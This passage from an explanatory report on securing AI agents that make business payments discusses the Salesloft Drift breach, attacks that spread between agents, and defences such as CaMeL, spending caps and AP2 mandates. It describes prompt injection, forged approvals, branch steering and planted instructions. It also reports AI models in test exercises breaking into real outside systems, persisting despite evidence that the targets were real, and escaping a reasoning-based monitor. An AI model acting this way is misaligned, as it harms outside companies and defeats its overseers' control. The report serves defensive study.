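that is, actions that appear in both sets. This rule would have saved the firewall logs. It would also have stopped the Instagram takeovers, because a stranger has no right to reset someone else's password. But it is too strict for a negotiating agent. The hinge supplier has no permissions at all in the furniture maker's systems, and its email should still lead the agent to write a counteroffer.

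In the agencies' support-ticket scenario, an agent sorts customers' requests and looks up their accounts. The company connects an outside scheduling component without reviewing it properly. The system sets the agent's permissions at start-up and doesn't check them again, so when an attacker compromises the component, the agent can still use sensitive account functions that should need a fresh check for every request. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because nothing separates them from the first agent.

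Agents that create other agents can extend a path like this further. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that this need not increase the reach of a compromise if each agent can pass on only permissions it already has and a share of a fixed damage budget. Every resource has a damage rating, and an agent can use a resource only if it has permission and the rating fits within its remaining budget. Each sub-agent's options are then a subset of its parent's, so an attacker who takes over a sub-agent can do no more than that sub-agent could.

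The proof covers what the sub-agent can use directly. If the sub-agent can also send a false report to an agent with wider permissions, the attacker may gain access to more. Many companies also lack the basic protection. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) examined four widely used agent frameworks and found that three had no built-in way to confine agents and one had only a partial one. A company that builds on them has to add the missing confinement itself.

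### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, attackers followed a path like this to reach the data of hundreds of companies. Drift is an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft, which businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records. Drift got access with an OAuth token, a digital key that a program presents instead of a password, and Drift's systems held the tokens for all of these businesses.

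| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March to June | Attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, and downloaded files |
| By early August | They got into Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens |
| August 8 to 18 | They used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens |
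| September 5 | Salesloft took Drift offline |
| September 16 | Drift came back online |

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* describes the first intrusion in its summary of an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the dates of the data theft in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. They later found that the attackers had also used Drift tokens on August 9 to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

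The number of victims is uncertain. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Larsen said Google knew of more than 700 *potentially* affected organisations, while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". An online tracker, *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, lists 31 companies that disclosed some exposure, in one case only through an email account. Many are security companies, including Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and CyberArk. They may have been more willing than others to disclose a breach, but their presence on the list suggests that security expertise didn't protect companies when a vendor they trusted was compromised.

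The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of the attack on its own records. The attacker got into Cloudflare's Salesforce system on August 12 and studied it over several days. On August 17, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the problem on August 23. An alarm triggered by the export would probably have come too late to stop the theft, but one triggered by the first strange login would have given Cloudflare almost five days to act.

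Customers had sometimes pasted keys into their support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, and it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Larsen and colleagues believe the attackers were mainly looking for credentials like these. As of CyberScoop's report in late August, Mandiant had not seen the attackers use the stolen credentials.

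A company that only lists permissions would miss this danger. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) distinguishes an access graph from an attack graph. An access graph might show that an employee can read a folder of code. An attack graph would also show that the folder contains a key to the company's cloud systems, so anyone who can read it can take them over. SpecterOps sells software that draws attack graphs, and some of its reconstruction of the breach is openly speculative, but the distinction is sound. An access graph of Cloudflare's systems would show no path from the support records to anything else.

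The attackers in this case used stolen tokens, and none of these accounts describes anyone deceiving Drift's AI model. The tokens worked without the model, so making the chatbot immune to prompt injection would not have stopped them. An ordinary contact form with the same access would have been just as dangerous. The AI may have mattered indirectly, by giving hundreds of companies a reason to connect an outside product to their customer records.

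### When agents believe each other

Failures can also spread through messages, without anyone stealing a key. An agent that accepts a false report from another agent may act on it with permissions the sender never had.

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) tested how failures spread in a system with four agents: a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor. The attacks included planting false content in the agents' shared memory and hiding a forged approval in a document that the system retrieved. The study separately measured how often an attack corrupted the targeted agent's judgement and how often the system took an unsafe action.

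With a separate authorisation step switched on, the attacks got past the validator 100% of the time, but the system took no unsafe actions. A company that looked only at the final actions would have concluded that its validator worked. If it then removed the authorisation step to save time, nothing reliable would have stopped forged approvals from reaching the executor. The test covered one small system and used attacks designed for it, so the 100% does not show how often validators fail in general.

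False reports can also spread without an attacker. In the agencies' cascade scenario, a small flaw in how planning, retrieval and execution agents divide up their work causes them to keep revising their plans and handing each other vague tasks. The extra work strains the system, and parts of it start to fail. Some agents then invent results, which later agents accept as true. In this degraded state, one agent picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system, and those instructions take control of a second agent. The scenario is hypothetical, and a real system would need several weaknesses at once for all of it to happen, but each step is plausible.

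A failure can also spread through a supply chain, where one false order grows at each company it passes through, or a power grid, where one false reading misleads both an agent and the check on it. Adding agents doesn't help if they all depend on the same false fact. If the delivery, purchasing and invoice agents all report that the hinges have arrived, but all three got this from the scheduling tool, the furniture maker has only one confirmation.

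### Malicious tools

A company can also unknowingly connect a malicious tool. The agencies warn about "squatting", in which someone publishes a harmful tool or agent under the same name as a legitimate one, or a similar name. Agents that choose their own tools are also vulnerable because they pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Some tools load new software packages while running, so a tool that was safe when tested may not stay safe.

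Mao and colleagues distinguish two ways a tool can cause a bad payment. It can give the agent false data, such as a wrong exchange rate, which leads the agent to make a bad decision. Or it can change the payment after the agent has made a good decision, for instance by replacing the supplier's account number. The company can catch a false exchange rate by comparing it with another source, but to catch a changed account number, it has to compare the outgoing payment with the one the agent requested.

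One flawed component can affect many agents. Virtuals Protocol runs a platform where people launch trading agents, and Mao and colleagues cite a flaw in it that could have affected every agent launched in the same way. As with Drift, the number of potential victims depended on how many customers used the product, not on how careful each one was.

### Tests that reached the real internet

A harmful package from an AI model in a badly isolated test spread to real systems in 2026. That September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

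In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target in its exercise.

In the graph, the test environment had an arrow to the internet, although its designers believed it had none. Saying in the instructions that the environment was offline could not remove that connection. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

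The missing isolation only partly explains the incidents. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models' behaviour was also misaligned, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to cause harm to finish the task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a later simulation of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

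Every incident involved a single copy of Claude, and Anthropic found no coordination between agents, so these are not cases of one agent corrupting another. Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. The validator in the four-agent experiment had the same weakness because it also relied on text from the system it was checking. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

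The models had been given a hacking task and ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, which seems reasonable for a procurement agent. The incidents are still good evidence that a capable agent may find and use a connection its owner doesn't know about. METR agreed to investigate them independently, with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff.

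### Many agents with one weakness

Two agents on the same model may fail on the same input, so adding a second agent to check the first may achieve less than a company expects. Suppose a fraudulent invoice needs approval from two agents, and a good forgery fools each of them with probability p. The chance that it fools both is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ measures how closely their mistakes coincide, from 0 for independent agents to 1 for agents that always fail together. If p is 10%, independent agents would both approve 1% of forgeries. If ρ is 0.5, they would approve 5.5%. If ρ is 1, they would approve 10%, and the second agent would add nothing but cost.

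Mao and colleagues make this argument about payments that need several agents to sign, and about systems that compare several models' answers. They do not measure ρ, so the size of the problem is unknown, but experience supports their argument. The manager in Anthropic's office shop ran on the same model as the agent it supervised and approved most of what it should have questioned. The competition attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran often worked on models other than the one they were written for, so the two agents' mistakes may not be independent even if the agents come from different developers.

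A shared weakness could also let an attack spread by itself. Mao and colleagues describe experiments on *prompt infection*, in which the injected text tells each agent to copy it into its outgoing messages. If an infected agent messages m others, and each obeys with probability p, it infects mp more on average. When mp is below 1, the outbreak dies out after infecting about

1 / (1 − mp)

agents in total, including the first. With 20 messages and a 2% success rate, this is fewer than two agents. At 10%, each agent infects two more, and the number doubles with every round until the attack runs out of new targets.

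This calculation assumes that the agents respond independently. If they all run on the same model and receive nearly the same text, most may obey or nearly all may refuse.

Agents can cause trouble together even when nobody has injected malicious instructions and each agent stays within its permissions. Mao and colleagues call one form of this adversarial herding. Suppose someone publishes a convincing false report that a hinge factory has burned down. A hundred furniture makers' agents, all running on similar models, might each sensibly order hinges early, and together they would create the shortage they were trying to avoid. A spending limit on each agent would reduce the effect, but no single company could see the whole problem.

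### Twelve routes and the evidence for them

Mao and colleagues searched for routes like these systematically by dividing financial agent systems into layers such as reasoning, tools, payment and identity. For each pair of layers, they asked whether a failure in one could bypass the other's defences and cause harm there. They identified twelve routes. The last column counts the works they list as direct evidence, meaning a confirmed incident, a demonstration or an experiment.

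| Route | How the harm spreads | Direct works |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to transaction | Injected text triggers a payment | 3 |
| Tool to reasoning | A tool's false data leads to a bad decision | 3 |
| Tool to transaction | A tool changes a payment after the agent has decided | 3 |
| Agent to market | A counterparty exploits a model's biases | 2 |
| Data feed to portfolio | Small false changes in a feed add up to a large loss | 2 |
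| Supply chain to integrity | A plug-in with a hidden backdoor alters transactions | 2 |
| Collusion to escrow | Agents that judge finished work conspire to release the money | 2 |
| Prompt to key | Injected text gets the agent to misuse its signing key | 1 |
| Identity to market | Fake identities build up trust and manipulate prices | 1 |
| Negotiation to compliance | Agents split payments to stay below reporting thresholds | 1 |
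| Model to authorisation | A backdoor in the model defeats a spending check | 1 |
| Regulation to integrity | A gap in the rules lets criminals launder money | 1 |

Mao and colleagues call three of these more speculative: collusion to escrow, model to authorisation, and regulation to integrity. They count at least one work as direct support for each of the twelve, but the count is generous. The two works counted for collusion to escrow describe payment systems that use judging agents, and the existence of such a system doesn't show that anyone has stolen from one. A single paper provides all the direct support for both negotiation to compliance and regulation to integrity. Prompt to key and identity to market also depend on one work each, although Mao and colleagues don't mark them as speculative.

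Mao and colleagues consider injected text, false tool data, altered payments and backdoored plug-ins the most immediate risks. This ranking is sensible because these attack routes need only a public input or a bad component. But the list would have given a company little warning of the Drift breach, in which attackers copied data with stolen tokens. The closest route on the list is the backdoored plug-in. Mao and colleagues were looking for routes specific to financial agents, so a company that treated their list as complete would miss some older ones.

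### Are these new risks?

Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify companies' existing risks through the access they inherit. Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, holds that a mediocre model with broad permission to change things can be more dangerous than a stronger model with tight limits. Lorica's main example is an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models' safety filters were switched off for the exercise, and the network isolation was weaker than the testers had assumed.

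The Drift breach supports Adenike Cosgrove and Ben Lorica's view, as does security executive Cory Michal's comment to CyberScoop that the abuse of such tokens had long been a known blind spot. If Cosgrove and Lorica are right, a company should spend its money on replacing keys, removing permissions and disconnecting tools it doesn't need, all of which security teams already know how to do.

Mao and colleagues disagree. They note that software has made payments for decades, but software that improvises, uses untrusted tools and takes instructions in ordinary language is newer. They argue that the danger comes from combining these abilities with irreversible payments. *Delegation Without Trust* adds that no single existing security standard covers everything a company needs when agents delegate to other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe AI systems as "fundamentally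 IT systems" that belong within existing security practice, but also warn that the complexity of agents introduces new systemic risks.

The real cases mostly support the older explanation of how attackers get in. Attackers used stolen tokens to reach Drift's customers, criminals took over Instagram accounts because a check that should have compared two email addresses was missing, and a configuration mistake connected Anthropic's tests to the internet. The explanation fits less well with what happened next in those tests. An ordinary program that reached the internet by mistake would probably have stopped with an error, but Mythos 5 kept working around obstacles until it had broken into a real company.

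The spread of deception from agent to agent is the newest risk, and the evidence for it still comes from experiments and invented scenarios. A company that has to choose which risk to address first should therefore start with its keys and permissions. But a list of permissions would miss some paths to the payment system, because a delivery agent without permission to make payments can still cause one by reporting that an order of hinges has arrived.

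## Limiting what an agent can do

Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent proposes to pay the hinge supplier $5,000. The payment could be wrong because the agent misread an invoice, a criminal sent it a forged one, or a thief is using the agent's key. A company needs more than one limit between the proposal and the bank, because every limit lets some kind of bad payment through.

### Eight limits on one payment

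| Limit | How it applies to the payment | What it helps against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | The agent has its own account and doesn't borrow a buyer's login | Takeover, because the company can shut out the agent alone | An agent that errs or is deceived while using its own account |
| Short-lived credentials | The agent's key to the payment system expires after ten minutes | Takeover with a copied key | A thief who controls the agent and receives each new key |
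| Least privilege | The agent can pay approved suppliers but can't edit their bank details | Error, deception and takeover, by making fewer bad actions possible | A wrong payment to an approved supplier |
| Permission at each action | Software checks this payment just before it goes out | Outdated permissions and altered requests | A payment that meets every rule but shouldn't happen |
| Spending cap | The agent can pay at most $5,000 at a time | Single large errors and thefts | Many smaller ones |
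| Human approval | A buyer confirms the payment | Errors and forgeries the buyer can recognise | A forgery that fools the buyer too |
| Logging | The system records who asked for the payment and which invoice led to it | Slow detection, whatever the cause | Everything lost before someone reads the log |
| Reversal | The payment waits 24 hours before it leaves the bank | Any problem that someone notices within a day | Problems that come to light later |

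Several of the other limits depend on the agent having its own identity. If the agent used a buyer's login, it would have all her permissions, and the log would list its payments under her name. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys. The company should also keep a register of approved agents and refuse any agent or key that isn't on it.

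Short-lived credentials would have helped in the Drift breach, where attackers used stolen tokens over ten days. A token that expires after ten minutes is of little use to someone who has only copied it. But the attackers had got into Drift's cloud systems and might have been able to collect new tokens from there as the old ones expired.

Least privilege is tedious to apply because someone has to work out what the task needs. To pay an invoice, the agent must read the supplier's invoices and contract and create a payment to the account on file. It doesn't need other suppliers' contracts, and it should never be able to change its own permissions. The agencies also suggest using separate agents for reading and acting, which helps only if the company restricts what passes between them. If the reading agent can send free text to the paying agent, it can pass on malicious instructions from an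 invoice. Limiting the message to an invoice number and an amount leaves little room for such instructions.

Checking permission at each action means checking the request itself, since a system that only verifies the agent's login would let it pay anyone. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, describe a system that ties each approval to one exact request. When an agent proposes to send an invoice to an approver, a trusted program writes out the recipient, the channel, the version of the invoice and the other important fields in a fixed order. It then calculates

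h = HMAC(k, request)

where k is a secret key and HMAC is a standard function whose result changes if any part of the request changes. A policy program approves that value of h. Only one other program, the executor, can carry out the action. It recalculates h from the request it has received and refuses if the two values differ, if the approval is old, or if someone has already used it. An attacker who changes the recipient after the approval therefore gets nothing.

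SecureClaw also keeps sensitive documents away from the agent, which sees a reference number and a short summary instead. Ma and Schmid tested it with GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, a common benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while exposed to text written to redirect them. SecureClaw reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 31% to 0.6%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70% to 61%. The guarantee holds only if attackers don't control the trusted programs. Ma and Schmid also don't claim that every action the policy allows is what the user wanted. If the forged invoice contained the wrong account number from the start, and the policy allows payments to that account, the executor will pay the criminal.

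### How much a capped agent can lose

A cap of $5,000 per payment sounds cautious. But if the agent can make 40 payments an hour and nobody notices a problem for three hours, the most it can lose is

$5,000 × 40 × 3 = $600,000

Every one of those 120 payments is within the cap. The company therefore needs a cumulative cap as well. If c is the cap on each payment, n the number of payments an hour, T the hours until someone notices and C the cumulative cap, then

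loss ≤ min(C, c × n × T)

With a cumulative cap of $60,000, the agent has to stop after 12 payments, or 18 minutes.

The possible loss depends on how the cumulative cap resets. Suppose the fault starts on Friday evening and runs for 60 hours, until Monday morning. A cap that resets at midnight allows $60,000 on each of four calendar days, or $240,000. A cap on spending in any 24-hour period allows $180,000, because the agent can spend the full amount at the start, again after 24 hours and again after 48. If the agent must stop at $60,000 until a person lets it continue, the loss stays at $60,000.

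The running total has to include refunds and credits, which rose in Anthropic's shop when discounts fell. It also has to cover all the agents together, since five agents with separate caps of $60,000 can lose $300,000. The program that keeps the total must reserve the money before it approves a payment. Otherwise, when only $5,000 is left, it could approve two payments sent at the same moment that together exceed that amount.

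A daily cap can't be lower than the company's legitimate spending on a busy day. If the furniture maker sometimes pays suppliers $50,000 in a day, it can't set the cap much below $60,000, and on a quiet day a thief could take nearly that much. Separate caps for each supplier would help, because a supplier that normally receives $5,000 a month has no reason to receive $60,000 in an afternoon.

Many invoices allow weeks for payment, so holding each payment for 24 hours often costs nothing. If someone notices the fault after three hours, the company can cancel all 120 payments. If the fault runs for a 60-hour weekend, the payments from the first 36 hours will already have gone out, so the company should count the hold in working days. Exceptions for urgent payments need care, because a forged invoice is likely to be marked urgent.

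Neither caps nor holds protect secrets, because an agent that emails a contract to the wrong person spends nothing.

### Plans that outside text can't rewrite

All the limits so far take effect after the agent has decided what to do. Another approach stops hostile text from choosing the actions in the first place. The best-known design is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025. Simon Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works and how it builds on his own earlier proposal to use two language models, one that plans and one that reads. Here is how CaMeL might handle the instruction "Pay the hinge supplier's latest invoice":

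1. The planning model sees the instruction but never the invoice. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and the account number, and sends the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs something from the invoice, the interpreter passes the invoice to a second model, which can return a value but can't use any tools.
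4. The interpreter labels each value with its source. The account number came from an email, so its label marks it as untrusted.
5. Before the payment goes out, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policy. If the policy says that account numbers must come from the supplier register, the interpreter blocks the payment or asks a person.

Suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the company's contracts. The second model might follow it, but it has no tool for sending anything, and the program has no step that forwards contracts. The invoice could still contain a false account number, which Willison's earlier design would have passed straight to the payment step. CaMeL uses the labels and policies to address this flaw.

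This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the hostile text doesn't help the attacker. But the company has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and strict policies also block legitimate work. For example, the payment amount also comes from the invoice, so a policy that blocked every payment with an untrusted amount would stop the agent from paying any bill it had to read first.

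### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured this drawback by rerunning CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. They also tested their own agent, Randori, whose planning model can specify in advance which outside data to trust. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) created a much harder test in *AgentDyn*, with 60 shopping, programming and everyday tasks in which the agent has to change its plan partway through and follow some helpful outside instructions, such as a notice to log in before paying. Their test included DRIFT, a defence that starts from a plan but lets the agent depart from it after a further check.

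| Test and model | Protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, GPT-5.2 (Garby and colleagues) | CaMeL, policies off | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies on | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | Randori | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| Open-ended, GPT-4o (Li, Wen and colleagues) | None | 53% | 38% |
| Open-ended, GPT-4o | DRIFT | 30% | 0.8% |
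| Open-ended, GPT-4o | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

On the banking tasks, CaMeL's policies blocked the last attack that had still succeeded, but they also cut the share of tasks completed by nearly half, to 38%. That figure has a margin of error of about 27 points because there were only 16 tasks, and Garby and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with a system of their own. Still, the completion rate with a second model, MiMo-v2.5, also fell from 71% to 38% when the policies were on.

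Planning before reading stopped many attacks without any policy. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that would never normally appear in the plan, such as a payment when the user had only asked for a summary. The exceptions came from a task to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, which gave the attacker back all the control the design was supposed to remove.

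Randori's two failures are closer to the furniture maker's problem. The user asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. No rule about where data came from can separate a genuine bill from a forged one if the user has told the agent to trust the bill. Garby and colleagues note that several similar systems fail on cases like this, and they consider it the limit of data tracking. A supplier register would catch a false account number, but catching a false amount requires comparing it with the contract and the delivery record.

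They also found gaps in CaMeL's labels. Suppose a program sets a marker to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so the marker is never labeled secret and the program can email it to an outsider. An attacker would struggle to get such a program written, because the planning model doesn't read outside text, but the gap is a reason not to assume such tracking is complete. Randori's interpreter has a machine-checked proof that rules out this kind of leak, except where the plan itself treats outside data as trusted.

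The 0% on open-ended tasks follows almost directly from the test's design, because CaMeL fixes its plan at the start and every task in AgentDyn requires a new plan halfway through. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this, so AgentDojo probably makes such defences look more practical than they are. Li, Wen and colleagues also told the agents never to ask for confirmation, which rules out one obvious way to rescue a blocked task. Real purchasing includes work with predictable steps, such as paying a routine invoice, and work without them, such as finding a new supplier after a factory fire.

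### CaMeL on screens and in teams

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed plans on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, which seem a poor fit for them. The planning model wrote long programs with a branch for each situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the system completed up to 57% of the tasks it attempted, all of which the same model could do unprotected. That figure counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded, and the rate on the first attempt was 28%. The first-attempt rate is more relevant to a company paying an invoice, because repeated attempts could pay it more than once.

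An attacker can't add a step to such a plan but can still influence which branch the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. In their example, an advertisement looks like a cookie notice, and the reading model misidentifies it as one. The agent then follows the plan's instruction to click on the notice, which takes it to the attacker's website. Their extra checks, which compared the screen with the page's code or used a second model, did not reliably stop this.

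Connecting several CaMeL agents opens another security gap. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent reads a database, a second coordinates and a third sends messages. A user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but someone has planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The first two agents keep to their plans, and the coordinator pastes the summary into its request to the third. The third agent follows its own rules too, but it treats the whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user and sends the email.

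One proposed remedy gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and has the interpreter keep tool output out of the instruction channel. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the two channels. The attacks were fairly weak (GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without protection), so the design is a better reason for confidence than the 0.0% success rate.

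These designs seem to hinder agents less as models improve. On a separate set of multi-step professional tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 22 percentage points on average, but by 13 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Adding the two channels lowered those two models' rates by less than one further point. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without security policies, and such policies halved CaMeL's usefulness on the banking tasks.

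None of these tests covered bargaining, but a similar design might suit the hinge negotiation. The reading model could extract the supplier's latest price, and ordinary code could choose the counteroffer. The supplier's message could then affect the next offer but not the rules for making it. The reading model would never see the $4.40 limit, so no message from the supplier could make it reveal the figure. The agent would negotiate less flexibly and would miss any trade that nobody had planned for.

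### What a signed payment authorisation proves

CaMeL protects the buyer's agent, but the seller can't see how that agent works and wants evidence that a real customer agreed to the order it places. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, provides this evidence through *mandates*, digital records signed with a cryptographic key so that any tampering can be detected. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds. A Checkout Mandate covers what the customer is buying and goes to the seller. A Payment Mandate covers how the customer is paying and goes to the companies that process the payment.

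If the customer is present, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs it, committing to supply those goods at that price. The customer then sees the final cart on a *trusted surface*, a screen that the agent doesn't control, and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. This approval creates the signed mandates.

If the customer will be absent, she signs *open* mandates in advance, which contain conditions instead of a finished cart. The furniture maker might sign one for up to 1,000 hinges at no more than $4.40 each. When the agent finds an offer that meets the conditions, it closes the mandates for that purchase with its own key, which the open mandate authorises. A merchant who isn't sure what the customer wants can require her to come back and confirm.

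The merchant can check that the signatures are genuine, that the order matches the cart, and that it meets the conditions the customer signed. These checks would stop an attacker who tricks the agent into buying something else or spending more than the customer allowed. According to PayPal, the Payment Mandate also lets banks see that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in, expects this kind of evidence to make disputes easier to settle.

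But a valid signature doesn't prove that the agent chose well. The agent might accept the first offer, at $4.39, when another supplier would have sold the same hinges for $4.15, or fake reviews might persuade it to pick a supplier whose hinges break. Both purchases would meet the signed conditions and pass every check. The customer also approves only what she sees, so her signature is valid even if the agent left out better offers when it showed her the cart.

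Open mandates could weaken the buyer's position, because a merchant that can read a maximum price in the Checkout Mandate knows the buyer's limit before bargaining starts. The format lets a buyer show each party only the details that party needs, and the budget can go in the Payment Mandate instead. However, the documentation allows a merchant to be its own payment processor, so a company should find out who will see its limit before signing an open mandate.

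AP2 also doesn't establish who the agent is, as the payments company Eco points out. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol does that by adding a signed identity to the agent's web requests. Mastercard and Google have developed another format, Verifiable Intent, for proving what the customer approved. The two companies have given it and AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, which is to turn them into common standards.

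Few businesses seem to use AP2 so far. At the end of July 2026, Lumar's *AP2* rated its adoption as "early pilots", with no upward trend and its named adopters still running trials. This is a rough judgement, because merchants publish nothing about AP2 that Lumar's website-scanning software could count. The first version was designed for payments such as credit and debit cards, with bank transfers planned for later, so a furniture maker that pays its suppliers by bank transfer would have little use for it yet.

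### When a person has to approve

Most of these designs rely on a person at some point. CaMeL can refer a blocked payment to a person, and AP2 requires a person's signature. Human approval works well for a few unusual decisions, but it becomes less effective as the number of requests grows.

An agent that requests 40 payments an hour produces 320 requests in an eight-hour day. If a careful check takes two minutes, checking them all takes almost 11 hours. If one payment in 2,000 is fraudulent, the approver will see one roughly every six working days, after approving about 2,000 good ones. Clicking "yes" without reading will be right nearly every time, so people learn to do it. Willison, discussing CaMeL's warning about "user fatigue", notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack when he was jet-lagged.

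Better security can make this worse. If a company asked its staff to approve every task that CaMeL's policies blocked, they would have many requests to review, most of them harmless.

The approver also depends on what the screen shows. If an agent misled by a forged invoice writes the summary, it may say "March hinges, matches contract" and leave out that the bank account is new. The company should take the supplier, amount and account number directly from the payment request, and have ordinary software highlight anything that differs from the last payment. The request will still match the forged invoice, so the approver needs to check it with a source the criminal didn't supply, for example by calling the supplier on a phone number the company already had.

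Requiring approval only above a certain amount reduces the number of requests, but an attacker who knows or guesses the threshold can stay below it. Requiring approval for changes, such as a first payment to an account or a price above the contracted one, would be more useful. That might leave a handful of requests a day, which a person could investigate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sensibly recommend that the people who design or run the system decide when approval is necessary. If the agent made this decision itself, an attacker could persuade it not to ask.

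### Official caution and commercial practice

The agencies' May 2026 guidance sorts the dangers of agents into five categories, and each could affect the $5,000 payment.

| Category | The danger | A possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone impersonates it | The agent can also change suppliers' bank details |
| Design and configuration | The company sets up the system insecurely | The agent can still pay a supplier that the company dropped this morning, because software checked its permissions only at start-up |
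| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or someone manipulates it | The agent has orders to avoid late fees, so it pays a disputed invoice |
| Structural | Connections between agents and tools spread a failure | A false delivery report from another agent triggers the payment |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Three agents each made part of the decision, and their logs don't fit together |

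The agencies' main recommendation is that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access. Organisations should start small, widen an agent's access and autonomy as evidence accumulates, and reduce both if it fails. They should also consider whether they need an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping a repetitive process may be safer than automating it. Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies want companies to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

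Many companies have already gone further. Walmart's system closes supplier deals without human approval, C.H. Robinson's agents send customers quotes that look binding in 32 seconds, and Meta let a support tool start password resets. The guidance acknowledges at the start that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence.

A company can avoid some of this conflict by judging each action instead of each agent. The agencies suggest classifying actions by likely impact, probability of harm and reversibility. A $5,000 payment to a long-standing supplier, held for a day and covered by a cumulative cap, is probably low-risk for Walmart and arguably for the furniture maker too. Changing the supplier's bank details isn't low-risk, even though it moves no money, because every later payment depends on those details. Meta's password resets wouldn't have counted as low-risk either.

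A 24-hour hold or a second approver takes away some of the speed that companies are paying for, and the guidance doesn't estimate how much. It also illustrates the dangers with invented scenarios and doesn't measure how much each control reduces losses. Its order of priorities still seems right for now, because a company can widen an agent's permissions later but may not be able to recover payments the agent has already made.

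Companies that want an official standard for agents' identities will have to wait. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper discusses how organisations should identify agents and control their access, and proposes a project to adapt the methods they already use for other accounts. It drew more than 600 formal responses, and a conference session on the feedback and NIST's next steps was scheduled for November 10 (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Because a concept paper is an early step, finished guidance may not come soon. In the meantime, the joint guidance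 refers companies to existing frameworks such as OAuth, the system behind the tokens that attackers stole from Drift.

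## Who bears the loss when an agent errs or is deceived

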